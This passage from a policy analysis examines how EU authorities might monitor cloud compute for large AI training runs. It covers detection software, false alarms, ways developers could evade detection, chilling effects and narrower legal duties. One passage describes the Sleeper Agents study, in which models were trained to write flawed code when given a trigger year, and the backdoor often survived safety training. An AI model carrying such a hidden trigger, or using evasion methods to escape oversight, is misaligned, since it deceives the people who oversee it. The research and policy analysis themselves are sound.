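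The ceiling also covers everything the customer did with the chips, whether it trained one model, twenty small ones or none. A provider can estimate the number of operations more accurately by measuring how busy the chips were, or by estimating this from their power draw, although power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Even a perfect count of operations would be only an upper limit for any one model, because some may have gone into other work.

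This makes usage records weak evidence that a developer under-reported. If a developer declares 6 × 10^24 FLOP and its provider calculates a ceiling of 2 × 10^25, both figures may be correct. Erben and colleagues note that two honest estimates for the same model, one from the hardware and one from its parameters and data, can differ by a factor of two. They would treat a more than tenfold discrepancy as evidence of a breach. A smaller gap would justify little more than questioning the developer.

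### How software recognises training

Workload classification tries to determine what the chips were doing. Answering a question only requires running the input forwards through a model's network. Training also requires working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, and this backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward step. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) conclude in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as just processing it.

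In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results at the same time. Their combined power draw rises while they compute and falls while they exchange results, so its peaks are high. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises measurements from cloud data centres in which training left about 3 per cent of headroom below the hardware's maximum power rating, compared with about 21 per cent for running finished models.

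In 2024, Heim and colleagues relied on older experiments. In one of them, software trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT supercomputer could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that such results would hold on a commercial cloud, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with standard software on a few kinds of hardware.

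Rahman and Tajdari's experiment came closer to the question a regulator would ask, which is whether a chip is training a model. They did 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 used finished AI models, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised nearly half of the training runs.

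Their software took nine readings a second that the chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. It combined the votes of 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the readings, to classify each 30 seconds of data as training or something else. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time, recognising 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1 per cent of everything else. When the researchers built the software without examples from one type of chip and then tested it on that type, its accuracy was above 99 per cent, which is encouraging because providers often install new chips.

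But these rates apply to half-minutes, not customers. A month contains 86,400 half-minutes, so at the same error rate a chip that only ran a chatbot would set off more than 2,600 false alarms. A provider would need a rule for combining the half-minute results into one verdict.

The readings also come from software on the machine. A provider that runs its own software beneath the customer's can probably trust them, but a customer on bare metal could falsify them. A separate power sensor would avoid this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software classified each recording as training, running a finished model or non-AI work, and was right 97 per cent of the time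 on models not used to develop it. The parameter update at the end of each training step was particularly recognisable. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but a five-second sample taken in practice might not.

### A meter for the whole building

Putting one meter on the power supply of an entire data centre would be simpler. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that searches such a meter's readings for the rise and fall in power that training causes about once a second.

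The rhythm isn't perfectly regular, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. Every step waits for the slowest chip, and overheating or a congested network can slow the whole run for hours. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Their software splits five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and finds the path through the frames that best follows a strong frequency without large jumps. A high score for that path suggests training.

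With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training. The meter only had to take two readings a second. But Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power data, because measurements from whole data centres are proprietary. They based the training part on published measurements but had to devise the chatbot part themselves.

They also assumed that one job drew 90 per cent of the peak AI power in the building. That is reasonable for a site leased to one developer, but a commercial data centre may have dozens of customers whose patterns of power use overlap. A provider would probably have to meter each large customer separately.

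The method detects a rhythm, but lawful work can have a similar one. Kimpson and colleagues mention, as examples, running a finished model on a large batch of test questions and groups of servers that only process incoming prompts. The chips' power management can also produce a regular rhythm.

### When the customer does not cooperate

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated workload classification as ready to use where customers cooperate, but found that nobody had systematically tested it on customers trying to hide their training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) listed workload classification among the field's unsolved problems.

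The three experiments published since April have started to test whether software can detect disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise. Their software caught about 95 per cent of training under disguises it had not been shown when the person hiding the training didn't know how the software worked, but between 43 and 87 per cent when that person had studied it. Gargiulo and Kulp caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of their four disguises but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. A rule they added for that disguise raised this to at least 98 per cent.

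In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. But few disguised runs can stay hidden all the time, and software that added up the evidence over a day caught 87 per cent of disguised runs. It raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the remaining 13 per cent.

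A published list of signals would be legally safer, but it could also help customers evade detection. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the software did worst against people who knew how it worked.

The experiments were also far smaller than a run of 10^25 FLOP, which needs thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, Gargiulo and Kulp used one, and Kimpson and colleagues used none for their detection results. Rahman and Tajdari found jobs easier to recognise on eight chips than on one, so larger runs may well be easier still, but that is an extrapolation. Both experiments on real hardware used only Nvidia chips, while Google and Amazon also rent out chips of their own design. The researchers knew what each job was because they had started it themselves, whereas a provider would have to ask the customer, who may lie.

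### Ten true alarms and a hundred false ones

Even very accurate software can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm if what it looks for is rare. Suppose providers host 10,000 large jobs in a year, and ten of them are training runs that a regulator would want to know about. If the software is right 99 per cent of the time about both those ten and the other 9,990, it would correctly flag about ten jobs and wrongly flag about 100.

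It will flag 9.9 of the ten training runs, so about ten true alarms. It will also flag 1 per cent of the other 9,990 jobs, which makes about 100 false alarms. Only one alarm in eleven is correct. In general:

share of alarms that are correct = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of jobs that are of concern, d the share of those that the software detects, and f the share of other jobs that it flags by mistake. The false-alarm rate f makes the most difference:

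| Detects | Wrongly flags | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 98.9% | 3.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |

The third row uses the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured for half-minute intervals, assuming they also apply to whole jobs. In their experiment, 97 per cent of alarms were correct, but more than 60 per cent of the runs were training. With the same software, a far smaller share of alarms is correct when training is one job in a thousand. The fourth row shows why Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high for a system that reports people to a regulator.

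Ten out of eleven alarms in the main example would be wrong, an even worse rate than in the screening of air passengers. The Court of Justice let that screening stand because people checked every match. People could also check the roughly 110 alarms a year in the main example, but cutting off that many customers would be unacceptable.

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to check billing records first. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 jobs used enough chips for long enough to reach the threshold, and all ten training runs are among them. If the software examines only those 200, it still raises about ten true alarms but only two false ones. Heim and colleagues recommend this kind of initial filter. It also spares the provider from classifying the other 9,800 jobs, which makes the monitoring easier to justify under Article 8 and the Charter.

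A second classifier would cut 100 false alarms to one if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. It would help less than that, because a lawful job whose activity over time resembles training could easily mislead both.

### A large training run is not necessarily a dangerous one

Even perfect detection software would show only that a customer was training a model. The ten runs in the example might be for three chatbots, two video generators, a weather model, a translation system and three failed experiments. The power draw and the traffic between chips would not show whether one of those chatbots could help someone make a weapon.

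The case for using compute anyway is that more of it has generally produced more capable models, and regulators can estimate it before a model exists. Erben and colleagues consider it the best proxy available at that stage, though they acknowledge that its link to capability has weakened. They recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, not to track a fixed level of capability.

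A fixed compute threshold gradually misses more models with the abilities that worried lawmakers, because developers keep finding ways to train with less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. It would be just as capable, but its developer would no longer appear in reports based on the original threshold. The threshold also gradually covers more ordinary companies, because chips are getting cheaper. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate from 2024 that 10^25 FLOP cost roughly $7 million, and they expect the price of each operation to keep falling.

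Providers would also miss small specialised models. A model trained only on biological data might be better at designing a toxin than a chatbot trained with a thousand times as much compute. Its developer might rent only fifty chips, too few for any provider to notice. The Commission could still classify such a model as posing systemic risk once it knew the model existed, but usage reports wouldn't help the Commission find it.

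Developers have also moved more of the work to later stages of training. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent a significant share of its compute on teaching a model to reason. In this training, the model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, and that computation looks like ordinary use of a finished model. A classifier that learned to recognise the first stage of training could miss this later stage. A customer can also start from an open-weight model that somebody else trained, in which case the customer's provider sees only the last part of the total computation.

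A finished model can often do better if it gets more computing power for each question, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best. Erben and colleagues leave this computing out of the training threshold, since it usually happens after the developer has released the model. But it makes classifying workloads riskier for a provider. A customer running a stolen model on 10,000 chips might be more dangerous than anyone training a new one, and software that looked for training would not flag that customer. A report of chip-hours, without classification, would at least include them.

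### Customers beyond a provider's view

Some training would escape these duties because of where it happens or who owns the chips. A customer could also divide its work among several accounts or several providers. A single provider can notice split accounts fairly easily, because it sees all its data centres and can compare the accounts' owners. Work split among providers is much harder to notice, because each provider sees only its own part.

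Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run across providers would be impractical for the most advanced models. Each new generation tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below it at each one. But a run only slightly above the threshold would need far fewer, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is no longer above today's leading models. An authority could look for split runs by adding up reports from every provider, but providers would then have to report customers who use well below 10^25 operations, including many more lawful ones.

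Spreading training across distant sites would make detection even harder. One of providers' best clues to a large training run is currently its use of a single, tightly linked cluster, and this clue will become less useful if developers learn to train efficiently over slower connections. Ansari reports that classification already becomes less accurate when several providers share the work.

A developer could also rent chips abroad. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, and conclude that the EU would need either to enforce its law beyond its borders or to cooperate with countries such as the United States. The figure counts data centres, not AI chips, so Europe's share of the computing power suitable for large training runs could be quite different. The AI Act still applies to a developer that sells its model in the EU, wherever it trained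 the model. But a European reporting duty would be hard to enforce against a provider in Texas that rents chips to a company in California. The United States can influence foreign data centres because their operators want American chips, and the EU has no equally simple way to do so.

Some developers own their chips, so there is no outside provider to report their training. Erben and colleagues cite Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which at half their top speed could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 16 hours. Regulators would need other evidence, such as chip sales, satellite images, electricity use and tips from employees. A power meter on the building could be more useful here than in a public cloud, because regulators wouldn't have to rely on the owner's word and one developer may be using most of the electricity. But they would need a legal right to install it.

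### How well does a duty have to work?

Gaps this large would not necessarily make a monitoring duty unsuitable for its purpose, and therefore unlawful, under EU law. In *UPC Telekabel v Constantin Film* (2014), the Court of Justice of the EU considered an order that told an Austrian internet access provider to block a website offering films without their owners' permission. The order didn't say how to block the site, and the provider could avoid a penalty by showing that it had taken all reasonable measures.

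Wolters Kluwer's *CJEU in UPC Telekabel Wien* explains that the Court accepted it might be impossible to stop all infringements. Blocking could be imperfect, but it had to prevent access to the films or at least make access difficult, "seriously discouraging" people from trying. It also could not unnecessarily deprive users of lawful information. According to the CJEU (2014) press release, users and the provider must be able to assert their rights in court.

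By this standard, usage reporting looks suitable for finding commercial models that developers haven't declared. A company can't hide from its provider how many chips it has rented. To avoid a report, it would have to split the project, move it abroad or buy the hardware, and each takes money or time. A company that sells to European customers also risks a fine if the Commission finds out.

Classification might pass too, mainly because disguising training is so expensive that many companies would find it cheaper to notify the Commission. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The two that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' method needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model, which would add at least $6.5 million to the cost of a $7 million run. The extra compute was measured on a very small model, so the cost at full scale is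 uncertain.

Neither duty would have much effect on a hostile government with its own data centres. Lawmakers would therefore find it easier to defend a law meant to check developers' declarations than one meant to keep dangerous AI from foreign states.

The Telekabel ruling gives less support to monitoring that harms lawful customers. The Court required measures to be "strictly targeted", and software that raises ten false alarms for every true one doesn't meet that standard unless the provider does nothing worse after an alarm than ask the customer a question. The ruling also doesn't permit general monitoring. The Court could let the provider choose the method because the order named the website to be blocked. An order to take "all reasonable measures" against dangerous AI training would let the provider choose the target as well.

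## Chilling effects and costs for lawful customers

Monitoring can harm lawful customers even if no provider ever reports them. A *chilling effect* occurs when people give up a lawful activity because they fear being watched or wrongly suspected. For example, a biologist might drop a study of how viruses spread rather than explain it to a cloud company. Monitoring can also harm customers directly, through delays, refusals and compliance spending, even if they have no such fear.

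Direct costs are fairly easy to calculate. A company that reserved 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, and had to pay for them while the provider checked who owns the company, would lose $480,000 for each day of delay. Chilling effects are harder to measure, because researchers have to work out what people would otherwise have done. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) acknowledged that scepticism about chilling effects was not new and that the evidence still had significant gaps.

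### Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether the news had put people off reading about terrorism. Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched the US Department of Homeland Security's list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "nuclear enrichment", and compared their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

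Average monthly views fell by nearly a fifth after the leaks, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. A statistical model that allowed for the existing trend showed an immediate drop of more than 30 per cent.

The evidence that the effect lasted depends on excluding one article, the page on Hamas, whose views soared during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. With that page included, the long-term trend didn't change significantly after June 2013. Without it, views dropped immediately by just under 25 per cent, and a rise of about 41,000 views a month became a fall of about 26,000.

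Penney had no true control group, because the news could have affected everyone. This became a problem when his work served as evidence in a lawsuit by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, against the NSA. The US Department of Justice asked Salzberg, a statistician, to review it. Salzberg objected in the *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019) that Penney's comparison articles had already behaved differently before June 2013, and also found no long-term decline in data that ran to 2018. Penney called this analysis flawed in his *Reply Declaration* (2019).

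The sudden drop is reasonably good evidence that some people avoided these subjects for a while, but the evidence for a permanent change is much weaker.

### An experiment with news articles

An experiment can supply the missing control group. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) sent 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland a notification and a news article every three days for six weeks. Each time, they randomly chose whether the material mentioned the collection of personal data. For example, one version of an article covered new abortion bans in American states, while the other covered women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that someone would use the data against them.

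When people had just read about data collection, their comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable fell by 13 per cent for searching for information on the topic and by 23 per cent for answering a personal question.

Festic and colleagues call these effects small but suspect they are larger in everyday life, because participants trusted the university running the study. However, the articles raised participants' sense of being watched by less than a tenth of a point, less than the fall in their comfort with sharing opinions. Some of that fall may therefore have come from the articles' alarming content rather than from feeling watched.

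Other studies give mixed results. Marthews and Tucker studied 41 countries and found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell after the Snowden leaks. But researchers who examined more than 7 million Facebook comments found little sign that people censored themselves when a German law against online hate speech took effect. Daoust Braun (2026) notes that the effects researchers find "tend to be small".

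### Do companies behave like Wikipedia readers?

These studies are weak evidence of how a company would react if its compute provider had to monitor it. A reader loses almost nothing by skipping an encyclopaedia article. A company with a $50 million training project has investors, lawyers and a product to sell, and it is unlikely to abandon the project because its provider reports chip-hours. It might buy its own chips or train in another country instead, which would be a burden caused by the law but not quite a chilling effect.

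Some research covers organisations, but mostly very different ones. A UN report by Gina Romero drew on evidence from 84 countries and territories, as Tech Policy Press' *The quiet erosion of collective action under digital surveillance* explains. The people it covers include human rights defenders and journalists targeted with digital surveillance. Romero wrote that the impact on associations had "received far less attention" than the impact on individuals, according to Computer Weekly. No comparable study of companies or universities that train AI models appears to exist.

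The evidence applies best to individual researchers. A doctoral student choosing between two topics can easily pick the one that needs no explanation, and nobody will notice that the other study was never done. The readers Penney studied also avoided particular subjects. A report of chip-hours gives researchers little reason to prefer one topic to another, because it doesn't reveal a project's subject, but a duty to inspect files for signs of danger gives them a strong reason to avoid anything that sounds dangerous.

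### Why a cautious provider reports too much

A provider that must report "suspicious" customers has to decide how suspicious is suspicious enough. If the law punishes silence but not false alarms, reporting is worthwhile whenever

p × F > c

A provider expects to save money by reporting a customer whenever the chance that the customer is doing what the law is meant to catch, multiplied by the fine for failing to report it, exceeds the cost of filing a report. With a fine of €10 million and a filing cost of €500, that means reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of doing so. This calculation leaves out the harm to innocent customers, because the provider doesn't bear it unless they leave.

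Banks have faced this incentive for decades. Egan and Heim note that the 1985 fine against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reporting. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the US Treasury's financial crime unit.

Investigators follow up only a small share of these reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that authorities in the EU investigated about 10 per cent of them further. In a 2018 survey of 19 American banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for the industry, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4 per cent of its reports. These figures probably understate how useful the reports are, since an investigator may search old ones years later without telling the bank. Even so, most of the people in the reports never become the subject of a case.

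Too many reports can also make the useful ones harder to find. The economist Előd Takáts (2011) called this problem "crying wolf" and showed that higher fines can leave investigators with less useful information, because banks respond by reporting transactions they don't really suspect.

Under a criterion as vague as Egan and Heim's "significant ties" to a country of concern, a compute provider afraid of a fine could report a start-up because its founder once worked at a Chinese university. The burden would fall heavily on people with foreign backgrounds. EU law generally forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them. If a compute law copied that rule, the founder wouldn't know about the report and so couldn't correct a mistake in it.

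A duty to report every customer above a fixed number of chip-hours largely avoids casting suspicion on lawful customers, because the provider doesn't have to decide whom to suspect. Providers will still report many lawful customers, but only because of how much compute they use.

### When the provider is also a rival

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent chips to AI developers while also building their own models. They may already be able to guess from the number of chips a rival rents when it is preparing a new model. They could learn considerably more from monitoring. A statement of purpose would describe the customer's project. Classifying workloads would show how the customer divides its chips between training and serving users, and the provider could use this to guess how well the customer's existing products are selling. Inspection would reveal the customer's training methods.

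This worry has a precedent. In 2020 the European Commission accused Amazon of using confidential data about independent sellers on its marketplace to help its own retail business. Amazon disagreed, but promised in 2022 not to use such data for this purpose. The EU's Digital Markets Act now bars the largest platforms from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them, but only on services the Commission has designated.

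Sharing data between providers would make the problem worse. To catch customers who split a project among providers, Egan and Heim suggest *private set intersection*, which lets two companies find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the rest. But the names on both lists may be sensitive too. If Google learned that one of its customers was also renting chips from Amazon, it would know that it was competing with Amazon for that customer's business.

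Some providers also have a financial reason to be lenient with certain developers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so a report that stopped either developer from training could reduce the value of the provider's investment. A provider that had to judge which customers were dangerous might therefore be too strict with rivals and too lenient with partners. A provider that only reports chip-hours has much less room for favouritism, because an auditor can check its reports against its invoices.

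### Small providers pay more per customer

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A provider needs someone who understands the law, software to keep the records and a secure way to send reports, however many large customers it has. If these cost €2 million a year, a provider with €20 billion in revenue spends 0.01 per cent of it on them, while one with €40 million spends 5 per cent.

Egan and Heim expect their scheme to affect only a few providers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which can afford to comply. They acknowledge that critics often call the equivalent rules for banks costly and burdensome. They cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. A compute scheme would cost far less because it would cover far fewer customers, but smaller AI clouds that host large training runs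 would still have to comply.

The cost also depends on what providers are required to do. Lu expects the burden to be light if they report figures they already collect, but much heavier if they have to build tools to inspect encrypted data or judge what a model can do. A small provider may find it cheaper to turn away a complicated customer than to investigate it, as the three Spanish banks did with the money-transfer company Safe Interenvíos. If enough small providers did this, customers would have to go to the largest cloud companies, which are also the most likely to compete with them.

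### Research that looks dangerous

Safety researchers sometimes create the same material an inspector would be looking for. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They were testing whether standard safety training would remove this behaviour, and it often didn't. Their training data would look much the same if a criminal held it. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to learn who the researchers were and what they intended, which the files alone might not show.

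Most academic projects are far too small to reach 10^25 FLOP, but several projects sharing an account could together exceed it. Suppose 50 research groups at a university each rent 30 H100s through the same account for 90 days. Their 1,500 chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at top speed. The university would appear in the provider's report, although no group came anywhere near the threshold. Having to explain this would be a minor inconvenience for the university. But if the report automatically led to an inspection, the provider would read the files of all 50 groups, perhaps including medical data and unpublished results.

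Article 13 of the Charter provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and academic freedom "shall be respected". In a 2020 case about a Hungarian law that had forced the Central European University to move most of its teaching out of Budapest, the Court of Justice held that academic freedom also protects the institutions and organisation that researchers depend on. By analogy, a university could argue that this freedom means little if its researchers must open their files to get computing power. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

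Lawmakers can also limit freedom of research under Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Asking for a university's name and chip-hours hardly restricts research. Inspection restricts it much more, especially if researchers start choosing their topics to avoid being inspected. The AI Act already exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a compute law with no allowance for research would be hard to reconcile with that exemption.

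### Few customers and a grave danger

Supporters of monitoring can reply that hardly any of this will affect ordinary customers if the threshold is high. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4, which they used to set their threshold, cost $50 million to train. A company that can spend that much can also afford a lawyer to handle the paperwork, since even $100,000 of it would add only 0.2 per cent to the cost.

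The checks need not cause much delay either. Egan and Heim point out that customers usually negotiate such large orders with a sales team, and that the provider may already check whether they can pay. They expect most customers to be far above or far below the threshold, so few would risk crossing it by accident. Providers could also set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.

The harm that monitoring could prevent is also much greater than a few days' delay. If monitoring prevented someone from using AI to start a pandemic, it would be worth a great deal of paperwork and even some lost research.

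This is a convincing defence of identifying large customers and reporting their usage, provided lawmakers raise the threshold as more ordinary companies reach it.

The gravity of the harm is a weaker defence of inspection, even for very large customers, because it supports a duty only if the duty makes that harm less likely. Inspection could partly do the opposite, since some of the people it would discourage are studying how AI models become dangerous and how to prevent it.

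## Narrower duties that might survive

Regulators mostly need to know who is responsible for a large training run and roughly how big it is. They can learn this without requiring compute providers to monitor their customers. The options range from checking developers' own paperwork more closely to using cryptographic proofs that don't yet work for the largest models.

### Checking a developer's figures against each other

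In the simplest design, compute providers have no role. The developer reports its training compute, and the Commission checks whether the developer's figures are consistent with each other. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring each developer to estimate its compute twice, once from its chips and once from its model's parameters and training data.

Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters. The usual approximation from parameters and training tokens puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation that includes the extra work on long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would need about 67 days to perform the smaller total at 40 per cent of their top speed. If Meta had declared a run of only 30 days, the chips would have had to average about 90 per cent, far above the usual range, and the Commission would have good reason to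 ask questions.

Electricity use provides another check, because the AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. If a developer reports 12 gigawatt-hours and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the chips ran for about 8.6 million hours in total.

Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This could expose a false declaration, but it could also cast suspicion on a developer that has found a better way to train.

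The Commission can already ask developers for the underlying figures. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers must also keep records of how they estimated their compute, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains.

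This design misses a developer that lies consistently. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If it halves both the tokens and the chip-hours in its report, both estimates will come to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Even when the reports are accurate, the two estimates can differ by a factor of two, so comparing them can't reliably expose smaller lies either.

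An employee of a cloud company might report a breach of the AI Act. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches, and Erben and colleagues would like staff at cloud companies, as well as AI developers, to be able to use them.

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act is not an obstacle here, because no intermediary has to monitor anything. The legal weakness is that Article 91 of the AI Act covers only "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". The Commission can't use it to question a cloud company, and probably can't use it to question a business merely because it rents a lot of chips.

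### A usage record that the developer requests

A developer could support its figures with a record from its compute provider. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which regulators encourage developers to request such records but cloud companies don't have to supply them. The provider would give the developer a signed record of the type and number of chips and the hours billed. The developer would pass this on to the Commission, which would see only what the developer chose to send.

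The record is most useful to a developer that is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If it declares 6 × 10^24 FLOP and its provider's records give a ceiling of 9 × 10^24, it can't have crossed the threshold on those chips. If the ceiling is 2 × 10^25, the developer could ask the provider to measure how busy the chips were, and it would have little reason to object to a measurement it had requested. An average of 30 per cent of top speed would give 6 × 10^24, which would support the declared figure.

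A dishonest developer could use two providers and request a record from only one. A developer that wants to stay hidden won't request any. The record is also less convincing if the provider has invested in the developer or belongs to the same company.

Article 8 doesn't restrict voluntary cooperation, so the legal risk is that the arrangement stops being voluntary. If the Commission treated every developer without a record as a suspect, providers might have little choice but to produce records. Even then, they would only be copying their own billing data, which Article 8 probably doesn't protect.

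The larger problem is that a provider can refuse to give customers a signed copy of their own usage records. A short law could give customers a right to one. The Commission could probably also use Article 91 to ask a developer for invoices it already holds, although invoices are easier to forge than signed records.

### Reporting large customers from billing records

A reporting duty would also cover developers that keep quiet. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how it could work, though they had American export controls in mind:

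1. The provider gathers its billing records and its logs of which chips each customer had.
2. It calculates each customer's FLOP, using a standard assumption about how busy the chips were if it has no measurement.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the totals against all the chip-hours it billed.
4. It reports the totals to the authority or an accredited auditor twice a year.

The check in step 3 makes it harder for a provider to leave out a favoured customer, because some of the billed hours would then not be assigned to any customer. But reporting twice a year is too slow for a three-month training run, which could finish before it was reported. Reporting as soon as a customer crosses the threshold would be more useful.

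The provider would keep the detailed logs, and the authority would receive only the customer's identity and the totals. Ansari rated the use of billing data as ready to deploy in April 2026, but expected identity checks to need somewhat more work, mainly on coordination between providers.

A customer could still avoid being reported by moving from one provider to the next. If it rents 4,000 H100s for 25 days from each of four providers in turn, it can perform at most about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP at each, so no provider reports it, but the total could be up to 3.5 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rented cluster's speed as well as the total work. A rule based on speed would catch this customer, but also many lawful ones that need a big cluster for a few days.

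Like any usage report, it would also miss companies with their own chips and dangerous projects that need little compute.

This design needs a new law, preferably an EU regulation. It would probably satisfy Article 8, but it could face a privacy challenge. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics have called identity checks by cloud companies incompatible with privacy rules. That criticism seems too strong for the EU, where data-protection law allows a company to process personal data when a proportionate law requires it. The objection would be stronger if the law demanded more details about owners than the authority needed.

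### An order about one named customer

When an authority needs to know what a particular customer is doing, it could apply to a judge for an order that specifies the customer, the period and the data needed, and states the grounds for suspicion. The compute provider would supply the data, and the authority's own experts would interpret it.

More intrusive orders should require stronger grounds. An unexplained difference between a usage report and a developer's declaration might justify asking for existing billing records. Article 10 of the Digital Services Act already allows for such orders if another law authorizes them. Measuring the power draw of the customer's chips should require stronger evidence, such as a credible tip from an employee. Opening files should require evidence of a serious danger and a description of what the investigators expect to find.

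Often the authority can go to the developer instead. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's access to a model can cover its source code, parameters and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission's decision must specify the means of access and the deadline. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any shared ownership with the developer and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. These rules make it unlikely that one of the developer's competitors would examine the model.

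A separate order to the compute provider is therefore necessary only when the developer refuses to cooperate or might destroy evidence if warned. The design's main gap is that someone must first suspect the developer, and a careful developer with loyal staff and complete paperwork might never arouse suspicion.

The legal weak point is who approves the order. In a 2021 case from Estonia, the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation can't also authorise access to phone records for it. That ruling concerned individuals' communications data, but lawmakers would be wise to follow it and not let the Commission approve its own requests. The grounds for an order also have to be specific to the customer. If an authority sent the same order about every large customer each month, changing only the name, the orders would be general monitoring in practice.

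### Proving a run's size without showing its content

Ideally, a developer could prove how much compute it used without revealing anything else. The *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic tool for this kind of problem, lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it.

Proving how a model was trained isn't practical yet for large training runs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, describes proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs that a finished model produced a particular answer.

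Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer prove the finished model's test score. The developer first commits to the model's parameters, which fixes them without revealing them. An auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof doesn't show how much compute the training used, but a reliable test score could help the Commission spot models that are suspiciously good for their declared compute.

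Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record the training itself. Their software keeps a signed log with a fingerprint of the model and the data at every step, and replays a random sample of steps to check them. They designed it to prove which data a developer used, but a regulator could in principle also estimate a run's size from the logged steps. If the software replays a share p of the steps and the developer has falsified k of them, the chance that it replays none of the false ones is:

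(1 − p)^k

With 1 per cent of steps replayed and 300 falsified, that is about 5 per cent.

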